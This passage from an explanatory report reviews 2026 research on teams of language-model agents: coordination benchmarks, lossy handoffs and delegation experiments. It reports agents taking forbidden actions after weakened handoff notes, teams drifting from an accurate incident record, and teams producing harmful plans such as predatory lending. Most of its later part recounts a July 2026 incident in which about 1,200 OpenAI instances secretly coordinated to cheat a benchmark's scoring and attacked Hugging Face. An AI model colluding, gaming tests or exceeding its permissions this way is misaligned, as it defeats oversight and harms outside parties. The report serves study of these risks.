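The HiddenBench agents could not tell that the others held different facts. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, removed that difficulty by telling every agent that none of them had enough information alone and that they had to coordinate. They set 30 computing tasks at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number in a list split among the agents, one agent can collect everyone's partial results. In the middle level, such as computing a running total along the list, each agent depends mainly on its neighbours. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other. Teams of 2 to 100 copies had up to 100 rounds to exchange information.

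Liu and colleagues compared each team with a single instance of the same model that received the whole input. They call the loss the relative coordination cost:

1 − (team's success rate ÷ single agent's success rate)

If a single agent succeeds 80% of the time and a team 52%, the cost is 1 − 52/80 = 0.35, meaning the team's success rate is 35% lower than the single agent's. A cost of 0 means dividing the information did no harm, and a cost of 1 means the team never succeeded. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model. Each cell lists the single agent's success rate, the team's success rate, and the cost, in that order.

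| Copies in the team | Easiest tasks | Middle tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97%, 82%, 0.15 | 90%, 62%, 0.31 | 80%, 41%, 0.49 |
| 10 | 77%, 51%, 0.33 | 73%, 22%, 0.70 | 60%, 9%, 0.85 |
| 50 | 33%, 18%, 0.46 | 30%, 6%, 0.80 | 27%, 0%, 1.00 |
| 100 | 20%, 10%, 0.50 | 13%, 5%, 0.62 | 10%, 0%, 1.00 |

Two copies performed 15% to 49% worse than the single agent, and fifty copies performed 80% to 100% worse on the two harder levels.

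The single agent also got much worse as the lists grew, because each added copy brought more data. An agent's share averaged about 312 tokens, so the full input for a team of 100 averaged about 31,000, well within the model's context window of 128,000. On the easiest tasks, the longer input lowered the single agent's success rate by 77 points, and dividing that input among 100 copies lowered the success rate by only ten more. Much of the failure at the largest sizes therefore came from the weakness already seen in tests of long contexts. The ratios at the largest sizes are also shaky, because the success rates are small and Liu and colleagues ran each configuration once. Still, the team never did better than the single agent in these comparisons, even where the single agent failed four times in five.

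Liu and colleagues conclude that the agents exchange information well but fail to integrate it. The claim about exchange has good support. On the easiest tasks, one agent often became the collector without being appointed, which is efficient when every member needs the same total. As evidence of failed integration, they cite DeepSeek-V3.1, which scored 62% on the easiest tasks when answers had to be exact and 88% on a more lenient measure. In one run, 100 agents computing a checksum produced 12 different answers, with 86 agents giving the same one. In another, agents collected all the data but submitted 619 when the answer was 620.

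In their sample of about 300 runs, however, agents submitted answers before they had enough information in 37%, failed to agree in 30%, and miscalculated with all the data in 29%, with some runs failing in more than one way. One agent answered after hearing from 28 of the 100 agents. Stopping too soon was the most common failure, similar to what happened in HiddenBench, but agents also integrated information poorly.

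The scoring also makes the hardest tasks harder than necessary by requiring every copy to submit the complete answer, when in practice one copy could answer for the team. But changing this would not have solved everything, because on the hardest tasks, teams in which one copy appointed itself to collect the data never succeeded, while the other teams succeeded a third of the time. Liu and colleagues think the volume of data overwhelmed the collector.

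The agents exchanged information by direct message, by broadcast or through shared files, and shared files were not the best method for any of the three models. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 40.4% of the time with broadcasts and 31.5% with shared files. This is some evidence that a shared memory would not by itself make many copies into one mind. With shared files, an agent still had to decide which to open and work out what their contents meant for its own task.

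### What a message leaves out

Even a copy that communicates can send the wrong kind of message. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Suppose there are two types, each equally likely. If the agents tell each other the type, they know whether the order is right. If each instead reports how likely it thinks a match is, both truthfully answer 50% whatever they have seen, so the reports don't help them check the order.

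Probabilities are enough in other cases. Suppose three agents each watch a different sensor on a machine, and all three have read the same inspection report. What they need is the odds of a fault, meaning the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault. If the sensors err independently, the correct combined odds are

(O₁ × O₂ × O₃) ÷ S²

where O₁, O₂ and O₃ are the odds each agent has reached and S is the odds from the inspection alone. The division by S² is there because each agent has already counted the inspection, so multiplying their odds counts it three times.

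Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not. Three agents see the same inspection result, which is right 75% of the time, and each also has its own sensor, which is right 70% of the time. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, the inspection gives odds of 3 to 1 and each sensor multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each agent therefore reaches odds of 7 to 1, or 87.5%. The correct combined odds are 343 to 9, about 38 to 1, or 97.4%. Multiplying the three agents' odds would give 343 to 1, or 99.7%, which is far too confident because it counts the inspection three times. To combine the reports correctly, the receiver has to know what evidence the agents share, and their probabilities alone don't show that.

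Chu and Shen tested this on small open models. On orders that had to match in connector, capacity and temperature, combining the agents' probability reports by the correct rule gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When one model received the agents' specifications as facts, it got all 60 right. In nine versions of another task, the larger Qwen model's extra error from exchanging only probabilities was within 0.02 nats of the theoretical minimum (a nat is a unit of information, and a yes-or-no question with even odds is worth about 0.69). A better model could not recover this loss, because the messages do not contain the information.

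Organizations often pass judgements upward without the evidence behind them. Before the Challenger launch, William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard that everyone at Thiokol now agreed. He would have learned much more from the engineers' reasons for objecting.

Agents can send each other all their evidence, but this uses up space. Chu and Shen gave one agent a table of yes-or-no entries and told another which entry mattered. If the table holder does not know which of 64 entries the other agent needs, it must send all 64 bits. If the other agent asks first, the question takes six bits and the reply takes one. With messages capped at 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases when the question came first, and 74 when the table holder sent whatever fitted. Asking first no longer helped when a more compact code let the whole table fit.

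Asking first works only if the agent does ask. A small Gemma model left out the question in 32 of 50 exchanges and did no better than without the asking step. Agents could also answer wrongly when they had all the information. Qwen answered 22 of 25 cases correctly when it received a complete table of 1,024 entries, and all 25 after the researchers gave it more room to reason. More reasoning could not have fixed the connectors' failures.

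### Where teams win

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from Google, is the most thorough comparison of single agents and teams. The researchers tested nine models on six kinds of task, first as one agent and then in four kinds of team, in which the agents worked separately, reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or combined a coordinator with some debate. The single agent got as many steps in total as the team, so a team could not do better just by using more computation. The table gives average results, with each team's change as a percentage of the single agent's score.

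| Task | Single agent's score | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Work at a computer's command line | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

Over all six, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%.

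Teams suited financial analysis because its parts are separate. One agent read the news and regulatory material, another read company filings, a third assessed operations, and a coordinator combined the findings. A single agent had to do these tasks in turn and covered each less thoroughly. In Minecraft, a single agent that had to make a wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the right place and made the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the making to three different agents, although only the making needed doing, and spent its limited budget on messages.

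Teams also helped less when a single agent already did well. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent scores above about 45% on a task. Their statistical model accounts for only about 37% of the variation in results, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the set-ups held back for testing. Two of the six tests used only 20 tasks per set-up, and no team had more than four agents. Matching the budgets isolates the effect of organization, but developers often add agents to increase the budget, so teams may do better in practice.

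*Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested systems of one to seven agents on command-line tasks. Larger systems improved accuracy only if the underlying model was capable enough, and systems of intermediate size did best. Even then, of the tasks that the systems solved at least once, they solved fewer than half consistently. Together, the two studies suggest that teams help most when a model is good enough to work with others but the task is still too hard for it alone.

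The way a team is organized matters too. Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* describes the Virtual Biotech, a system built by James Zou's group at Stanford, in which a chief scientist agent directs copies of ten kinds of specialist and a critic agent looks for mistakes. The system cleaned up the records of 55,984 clinical trials, a job that thousands of copies can do in parallel. Zou has also found that a group of agents tends to compromise instead of deferring to its expert, even when the others know which agent that is. The agents had no rivalry to explain this failure to give information the right weight.

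The tasks that favour teams are mostly those where no copy needs to know what another has found until the end. In the accidents described earlier, by contrast, the records of undamaged shuttle flights and the 1976 ruling against General Motors mattered only to people working on something else at the time.

### Identical weights, separate knowledge

In HiddenBench and Silo-Bench, each group consisted of copies of one model, and the tasks gave no copy a reason to compete. This is close to the case Dai had in mind, with shared values and no politics. The copies still fell well short of what one instance could do. Even when the weights are identical, an AI made of many instances has one memory only if something moves the relevant facts between them. In these tests, that depended more on the procedure the researchers gave the copies than on how capable the model was alone.

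However, the single agent in these comparisons could fit its whole input into its context, which would not be possible with a large institution's information. The evacuation problem has 11 short facts, and even the long Silo-Bench inputs usually took up a fraction of the window, but the General Motors archive would fill thousands of windows. The alternative to a team there would be one instance that reads the archive in parts and keeps summaries, and it would lose facts in its summaries as a team loses them in messages. HiddenBench and Silo-Bench do not compare a team with such an instance. The best remedy in HiddenBench does not carry over either, because agents can tell each other everything only when there is little to tell.

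The researchers also used the models as released, mostly versions from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. A two-stage discussion procedure raised GPT-4.1's result from 3.7% to 80%, and the Gemini models shared information much more readily than the others, which suggests that much of the loss comes from behavior that training could change. Chu and Shen point to earlier work in which much simpler agents learned what to say, to whom and when, and developers have begun to train large groups of language models to cooperate. Training could teach a copy to ask before it decides and to send evidence along with its opinion, but a probability report would still not convey the type of connector.

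In all the HiddenBench and Silo-Bench runs, researchers decided which information each copy would get, and every copy received the full statement of the task. A model that divides up its own work has to write the instructions for each copy itself, and it can leave out parts of the goal as well as facts.

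## Experiments in delegation: which goals and warnings get lost

When a model delegates, one instance starts with the whole task and decides what information the others get. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor already work this way. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of such delegation, describes a main agent that splits a job into parts and launches a subagent for each, with a prompt written for that part and a restricted set of tools. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), a project in which agents turn mathematics into proofs that a computer can check, a subagent cannot see the main agent's conversation. The main agent can attach background notes, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. How well a subagent understands the overall goal therefore depends on what the main agent wrote down.

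### One agent against a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ethical limits survive this kind of division. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team wrote 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution harms someone.

In ten of the tasks, a consultancy writes a proposal for a client. Each task is based on real enforcement action by a different US federal agency, usually against a company. One client, for example, is a bank that wants more profit from its loans, modeled on Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory lending. In the other two tasks, a software team writes a program. One program recommends news articles from a collection that includes fake stories, which the researchers gave more views on average.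 The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging them.

The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and communicated by email. A communications director wrote the final proposal. In the software team, a project manager divided the work into tickets for coders, who shared one set of files but could communicate only by asking each other to approve finished work.

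The teams were compared with a single instance of the same model. On the consultancy tasks, it was also given a list of the team's roles and told to imagine the team's discussion before writing, so that a difference in role-playing would be less likely to explain the results. On the software tasks, it could take more steps than any one coder because it had to do the whole job.

Seven models from several companies graded the proposals from 1 to 7. They judged business value by the criteria of a consulting competition and ethics by eight criteria adapted from Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. The ethics score therefore measures whether a model follows its developer's rules, and Shen and colleagues claim no more than that. The software tasks needed no graders because the researchers could run each program and count the views, fake stories,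 costs and missed sepsis cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the ethics scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused the job more often, and refusals scored close to full marks for ethics. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the gap was 2.27 points. Teams scored higher on the business goal in both kinds of task.

In the bank task, for example, a single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, calling this predatory lending, and instead proposed financial education and fairer loans. The team proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000, steering them into repeated refinancing, and preparing documents to defend the scheme to regulators. According to Shen and colleagues' own summary on an Anthropic blog, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, on scales from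 0 to 1, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

The business criteria marked down any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the two scores are not fully independent. The ethics scores have better support. People who didn't know which system had written each proposal rated 74 of them, judging what would happen if a company carried them out. They also rated the teams lower, at 0.38 against 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model graders had put the same proposals at 0.42 and 0.85. Each proposal had only one human rater, and the raters were paid online workers with no training in ethics.

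### How the ethical limits disappeared

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts to explain the gap. When a manager agent divided a task, the limits it left out of the subtasks were the ethical ones, and these tended to get lost. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised concerns. Agents with narrow jobs, such as projecting revenue or searching the web, completed them without considering the harm. A single agent had the whole problem in its context and always reasoned about the ethics explicitly.

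In the news task, one agent in a team wrote documentation that listed minimizing misinformation as a goal. Another wrote the code that ranked the articles, and its formula ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Neither could see the other's work. The team's top 50 recommendations were 88% misinformation and drew 4.1 million views. A single agent given the same task wrote a formula that penalized suspect articles. Its recommendations were 20% misinformation, still above the 5% limit in the instructions, and drew 2.7 million views. The team's formula would have made sense in a tool that queues suspicious articles for a human checker, so the coder may have misunderstood what the list was for. The mismatch resembles the one that destroyed the Mars Climate Orbiter, where each program worked correctly on its own.

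Shen and colleagues also found that warnings failed to spread. Some consultancy agents emailed their ethical concerns to colleagues, who ignored them and then left them out of later emails. A refusal by an agent working alone ended the task, but when an agent on a team refused to take part, the others carried on without it. The agent that wrote the proposal therefore heard mostly from those who had gone along.

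Agents that did respond to a concern often softened a bad plan instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues say this happens because models trained to help people also accommodate each other. In the bank's case, this led to the paperwork for regulators.

Peer review did not reliably catch the problem either. In one run of the news task, a coder devised a way to test the program that favoured misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had itself written a more balanced ranking method but approved the work without mentioning the conflict. Approvers tended to run the existing tests and sign off.

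The way the emails were ignored resembles the structural secrecy that Vaughan described, which kept the engineers' objections from NASA's senior managers. In both cases the decision-maker received a one-sided account that nobody had planned. But structural secrecy filters information regardless of what anyone thinks of it, whereas in the consultancies colleagues received the warning and gave it too little weight. They then stopped writing to the agent that had sent it, so their misjudgement also made any further warnings less likely to reach anyone.

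All the agents in such a team ran on the same weights, but some objected and others did not because their roles and contexts differed. The copies had all learned the same principles, yet a copy assigned to finish a spreadsheet did not apply them. This counts against the idea that copies of a model will pursue the same goals because they had the same training.

These explanations come from reading transcripts. The teams also tried more kinds of solution than the single agents did, which may be another cause. On the sepsis task, single agents mostly asked a model whether to treat each patient, without showing it examples, while teams tried a range of methods. A wider search for cheap or profitable solutions will find more harmful ones, even if every agent remembers every goal.

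Shen and colleagues tested 90 versions of a consultancy with 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat and some arranged around a central agent. The structure made little difference, and the proportion of agents instructed to ignore ethics mattered much more.

### Models whose teams did as well as one agent

The result was different when the experiment was repeated with Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety when acting as an agent. The table shows the team's average score minus the single agent's, on scales from 0 to 1, calculated from Shen and colleagues' statistical model.

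| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy (ten tasks) | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams almost vanished in the consultancy and sepsis settings. Single agents scored about the same with both models, so the improvement came from the teams. The Opus 4.5 teams still had to divide the work, write subtasks and exchange emails, yet on average they respected nearly all the ethical limits that the single agent did. Delegation therefore does not inevitably lead agents to lose ethical limits.

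The teams' business advantage mostly disappeared in the same two settings, which suggests that much of the earlier advantage came from teams accepting plans a single agent would have rejected.

The news task had the opposite result. Opus 4.5 raised the ethics scores of both single agents and teams by about 0.21, so the gap between them did not change. A team of Opus 4.5 agents scored about 0.07 higher on ethics than a single Opus 4.1 agent. Better training of each copy made the team safer, but still less safe than a single copy with the same training.

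Averages also hide rare failures, which matter most when assessing the risk of disaster. On two consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and one about an election, some Opus 4.5 teams produced proposals with very low ethics scores.

The GPT models from OpenAI showed no consistent gap between teams and single agents. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and single agents were at least as effective as the teams. GPT-5-mini's teams often did worse on the business goal because their agents failed to send emails or put them in the wrong format. OpenAI does not train its models on Claude's constitution, so Shen and colleagues also graded them against OpenAI's own published rules. Under those rules, teams and single agents differed on only some tasks, including the bank's.

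These results show that the gap does not occur in all teams, but they are weak evidence that GPT teams preserve ethical limits. A single GPT-4.1 agent respected few of the limits, so a team could not do much worse. Opus 4.5 provides stronger evidence, because its single agents scored highly and its teams nearly matched them in two of the three settings.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a different kind of test, which gave six models harmful requests. Four of the models carried out more of the requests when they delegated to a second copy, and two, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, carried out fewer. However, the delegating copy was also under pressure to finish, and the single agent was not.

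*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that developers must establish alignment separately at each level of organization, because it does not carry over from the parts to the whole. But it concedes that none of the studies it discusses, including Shen and colleagues', shows that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Opus 4.1 may have had a weakness that rarely appeared in a single agent but was exposed by a team of narrow specialists. If so, training the individual copies could remove much of the problem, and two of the three Opus 4.5 results fit this explanation.

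### Does a model tell each subagent what it needs?

If limits disappear because nobody writes them into the subtasks, better instructions should preserve them. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can write such instructions. Each of its 110 scenarios gives a model two to six subagent roles, such as a coder and a reviewer, and 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role exactly the pieces it needs. One piece is always a distraction, such as a tip on laying out prompts, which might help the model write the instructions but is useless to the subagents.

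The researchers asked for the answer in two forms. In one, the model lists which pieces each role gets. In the other, it writes the prompts, and a program checks which pieces each prompt contains. An answer passes only if every role has all the pieces it needs and no others.

Across 33 commercial models from ten companies, the average pass rate was 17.2%. GPT-5.5 did best at 62.0%, and the next model reached 42.7%. Claude Opus 4.8, which is strong at programming, had a pass rate of 13.9%.

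The strict marking makes these figures look worse than the individual messages were. Opus 4.8 included about 95% of the pieces that the roles needed. If a scenario requires 20 pieces to go to the right places, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time independently, it gets them all right with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%, even before counting the pieces it should have left out. A main agent that is right about almost everything can thus still send out a flawed set of instructions most of the time. Whether that does any harm depends on which piece is missing.

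Models often failed to pass on the background to the whole job. Depending on how the scenario arranged the roles, they left it out on average for 12% to 39% of the workers who needed it and 17% to 45% of the reviewers. Sun, Ren and colleagues suggest that shared background is hard to place because it belongs to several roles, not just the one it most obviously concerns. An ethical limit on a consultancy's proposal, for example, applies to the revenue forecast, the marketing plan and the web search, so it may seem to belong to none of them. A reviewer without the background can check that the work is correct but cannot tell whether it serves its purpose.

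Models also gave roles information they did not need. When listing the pieces for each role, they included an average of more than two surplus pieces per scenario, though GPT-5.5 averaged only about one every two scenarios. This can cause failures too, because a coder that receives the private tests meant for the reviewer can write code that passes them without solving the problem. Giving every copy all the information worked well in the hidden-profile experiments, where no copy had to check another's work, but it would defeat a review that depends on keeping information from the coder.

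Newer models and longer reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.6 Sol, released after GPT-5.5, passed 35.7% of scenarios. On a subset of 30 scenarios, GPT-5.5 passed 63.3% with medium reasoning effort and 53.3% with either low or high effort. Asking three smaller models to list each subagent's needs before writing the prompts did not raise their pass rates.

*PerspectiveGap* grades the instructions but never runs the subagents, so it doesn't estimate how often a missing piece would lead to a bad result. A capable subagent might ask for what it lacked or work it out. The researchers also decided among themselves which role needed which piece, and another team might have decided close cases differently.

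### Warnings that arrive without their force

A written warning can reach the next agent and still fail to stop it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with invented office tasks. In one, an agent must send out a summary before a deadline, but the security review that policy requires has not been approved.

1. A reviewer with all the documents identified the obstacle. The researchers used only the 1,296 trials in which it did so correctly.
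2. A model wrote a handoff note. The researchers varied how it did this, for example by having it summarize repeatedly or defer the approval to the next agent.
3. Another agent, which saw the note but not the full policy, chose what to do.

When the note stated the obstacle plainly, the acting agent never broke the rule. When the note left the approval for the next agent to deal with, 76.7% of notes no longer presented the missing approval as a reason to stop, and the acting agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of trials. Repeated summarizing weakened 97.2% of the notes and led to the forbidden action 31.9% of the time. One example summary still mentioned the approval but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline.

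Putting the missing facts back did not always help. In one comparison, agents working from damaged notes took the forbidden action 81.2% of the time. Adding the fact that an approval was missing reduced this only to 73.4%, while an explicit label that the work must stop reduced it to zero. The notes had lost the judgement about what the fact meant, as happened with the shuttle's damaged seals.

The researchers instructed the acting agent to trust the note and not to stop for mere cautions, which may have made it more dependent on the note's wording. Telling it to check for authorization reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%, with the same distorted notes. Because the researchers chose how to distort the notes, the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents would write such notes unprompted.

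In an informal experiment by the writer Rohit Krishnan, agents weakened a record without being told to. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes how he simulated a service company with five agents, which ran operations, finance, customer relations, engineering and compliance. An important customer had suffered an outage. The cause involved a decision to hold back an approval, and evidence of it emerged over several rounds.

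The finance agent described the problem as one of release timing and did not mention the approval decision. Engineering built on that account and dropped the decision altogether. Operations then updated the work order from engineering's version. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but none corrected the record. The billing system ended with the outage clock stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to entitle the customer to credit and trigger a review. Krishnan ran the scenario with and without pressure from the company's leaders and saw little difference.

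A single agent working through the same scenario, with the same random seeds, kept an accurate record. Krishnan concluded that the agents were individually honest and that the error arose because each one fitted the story to its own job.

Krishnan's results are much weaker evidence than the controlled studies. He reports several cases of drift but no rate, and he found them only after trying scenarios in which the team behaved well, so his results show that such drift can happen but not that it is common. Agents stayed careful when the situation looked like a test of whether they would lie. They also did well when the evidence was plain early on, or when their prompts told them to read closely and revise outdated explanations.

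Krishnan's attempts to produce the drift failed when every agent could see the same lasting memo. He describes the company in those runs as behaving like a group editing one note. Shared files did not help the Silo-Bench teams in the same way, but those teams had to combine scattered numbers, while Krishnan's agents only had to keep one short account accurate. He suggests giving one agent the job of maintaining the record.

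*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared an agent that kept learning over several attempts with a chain of new agents, each continuing from what the last had passed on. The chain did as well as the single agent when each new agent received the complete record of earlier attempts, but worse when it received a written handoff. This was true of both large and small models, and telling the writer what to include did not remove the loss. Some rules become apparent only after several attempts. An agent that has not yet seen the pattern cannot put it in a note, and it may leave out details that would have let a successor work it out.

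Changing from one copy to another therefore did no harm in that experiment, which supports the view that copies of a model can take over from each other in a way that people cannot. But the complete record has to fit in the successor's context, and passing it to every subagent would remove much of the benefit of dividing the work. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) recommends delegating only when the parts of a task are loosely linked, and otherwise using a single agent. The parts of the bank's proposal looked loosely linked, because a web search, a revenue forecast and a marketing plan can all proceed separately. To see a reason to keep them together, the main agent would have had to notice that one ethical limit applied to all three.

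## Observed cases: many copies of one model acting at once

The delegation experiments used small teams, and either a researcher or a main agent assigned the work. In 2026, instances worked at the same time in far larger groups than in any test described so far, and some divided the work among themselves. About 1,200 instances at OpenAI did this in July without being asked, and in September the company announced that it had used 10,000 agents on a famous mathematical problem. Neither case was a controlled experiment, but both lasted for days.

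### Why copies of one model diverge

Two instances with the same weights and the same context calculate the same probabilities for the next token. They can still write different things, because the software usually draws each token at random according to those probabilities. Suppose two instances start from an identical prompt and pick the same token 99% of the time at each step. The chance that their first 500 tokens are identical is

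0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1%. After the first difference, each instance continues from its own text, so a small change of wording can lead to a different plan.

Turning off random sampling would keep two instances' outputs identical only while their inputs were the same, and in practice they rarely are. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and therefore its own record of what it had tried. Anthropic also gave them a shared forum, asked them to review each other's findings, and appointed a separate agent to make the final decisions, much as it might have organized 45 people.

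Two instances can have different goals even when their instructions are identical, because indexical words such as "my" and "here" refer to different things depending on who uses them. If a developer tells two instances to "finish your task", and one is repairing a login page while the other is speeding up a database, their goals differ. If both need the only test server, they will compete for it. Dai's argument that copies would have no conflicts of interest holds only if the copies care about the developer's whole project.

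The blogger Goedecke argues in *Help peer* that current models do not treat other instances' tasks as their own. He quotes the reasoning of an agent in the July incident, which began "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit" and went on to suggest that the group might find a method useful to everyone. He thinks the agent was looking for a reason why helping would benefit its own task, and that it would not have needed one if it had regarded all the tasks as its own.

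Goedecke thinks AI agents would escape the usual problems of self-interest only if there were a single powerful agent, or if all copies of a model shared an identity and could not imagine having separate goals. He expects neither. Hardware limits how large one model can be, but makes it easy to run thousands of copies at once. Developers might create a shared identity by giving a model a strong enough personality, but the copies could then lose useful variety, and an outsider might win a copy's trust by posing as another copy.

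One line of reasoning is weak evidence for a claim about current models in general. The rest of the July records contain much more on the same question.

### The July 2026 incident and its evidence

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of instances on ExploitGym, a test of skill at attacking software. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unauthorized message board and tried to cheat on the test. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

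Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 95% of the instances were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The instances sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. This is the largest documented case of near-identical copies organizing themselves, though each copy had its own task.

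The investigators had only six days on site. They began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, which contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts was far more complete, and the investigators could trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them. But it included only instances with some connection to the board or the attack, so it does little to explain why tens of thousands of others stayed away.

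Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that the investigators caught only later, and often adopted the viewpoint of the instance they were describing. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the group look better coordinated than it was. They also could not rule out that the agents deceived them deliberately, since GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. The message counts are therefore more reliable than the explanations of what particular instances were trying to do.

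### How the copies divided the work

The first message on the main board, on the evening of 8 July, was a few abbreviated words asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 instances had posted 1,188 messages. They often responded sensibly to messages that looked too short to understand, perhaps because copies of one model working on similar tasks already share most of the background and so have much less to explain to each other than strangers would.

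The next morning another instance arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. It chose a name to distinguish itself from the founder and asked for the founder's notes. After receiving them, it became the group's main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Instances that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Of 30 instances that the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

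The group also developed conventions for claiming and halting work. An "owner" was responsible for a shared resource, and instances used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO or STOP to block an action. In one team, only instance B was allowed to write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B did not reply. Instance D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule until it found an earlier case in which a colleague had waited and then stepped in. D then announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later posted its thanks and agreed to leave the file alone.

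Vetoes could also restrain the group. One instance asked for consent to email an outside researcher, but dropped the idea after another vetoed it as manipulative.

Some instances took risks for the others. One volunteered for an experiment on its own machine that might end its run, announced what it was about to do, and never posted again. Over the next ten minutes, others concluded that it was permanently lost and warned everyone not to repeat the experiment. An instance working alone could not have used this result, because getting it would have ended its run.

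Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached milestones that a single instance of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. But by 13 July the group had not found a general way to get past the test's scoring, which was its main aim. The investigators also found it hard to tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

### Where coordination broke down

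The main coordinator's reasoning mentioned "too many duplicate efforts". The founder of the board did not know that other instances had started another board about five hours earlier. At least three instances may have discovered a technique before the one whose version everybody adopted. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why the earlier versions did not spread, but none of their discoverers seems to have published instructions that others could easily use. The technique spread only after one instance explained it well.

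By the evening of 9 July, a day after it began, the board was too large to read. The list of its top-level entries alone took up 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at roughly four characters per token, more than three times the largest context windows in common use. Much of it consisted of fragments of files, but an instance would still have had to find the useful messages among them.

One instance responded by making itself a mailbox, which never received a message. About five hours later another instance invented the same thing, apparently without having seen the first mailbox. This time the idea spread, and a later mailbox collected 124 entries. The group could thus fix a problem with its own communication, but only after two instances had come up with the same solution.

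Conventions failed when instances ignored them or had no time to respond. One instance announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Another found that someone had changed shared code despite its HOLD, which meant a job would run the wrong program. It rushed to reverse the change.

On 13 July an instance reported that it had accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it had not intended. The board let anyone post under any name. Some instances then began to sign their messages cryptographically, using a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Nineteen instances published public keys within about two and a quarter hours and sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one other instance seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

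Goedecke cites the fear of impostors as evidence that AI agents collaborate much as people do. A unified mind would not have this problem, because it would not need proof of who had sent it a message. Copies may even be easier to impersonate than people, because they write in similar ways.

The group also depended heavily on a few members. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the instances stopped at the same time, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The eleven instances that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack had all stopped by early that morning. Activity fell sharply, although failure to find anything useful had also reduced interest.

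### A mistake that the whole group shared

The instances read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer as well as whether it was right. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI ran no such check. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the group's activity went into trying to get around the check they expected.

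The same belief motivated much of the attack. The investigators' AI analysts examined 100 instances that joined during the busiest hour and recorded every reason each one gave, so an instance could be counted under more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Instances out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts at the task | 89 |
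| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
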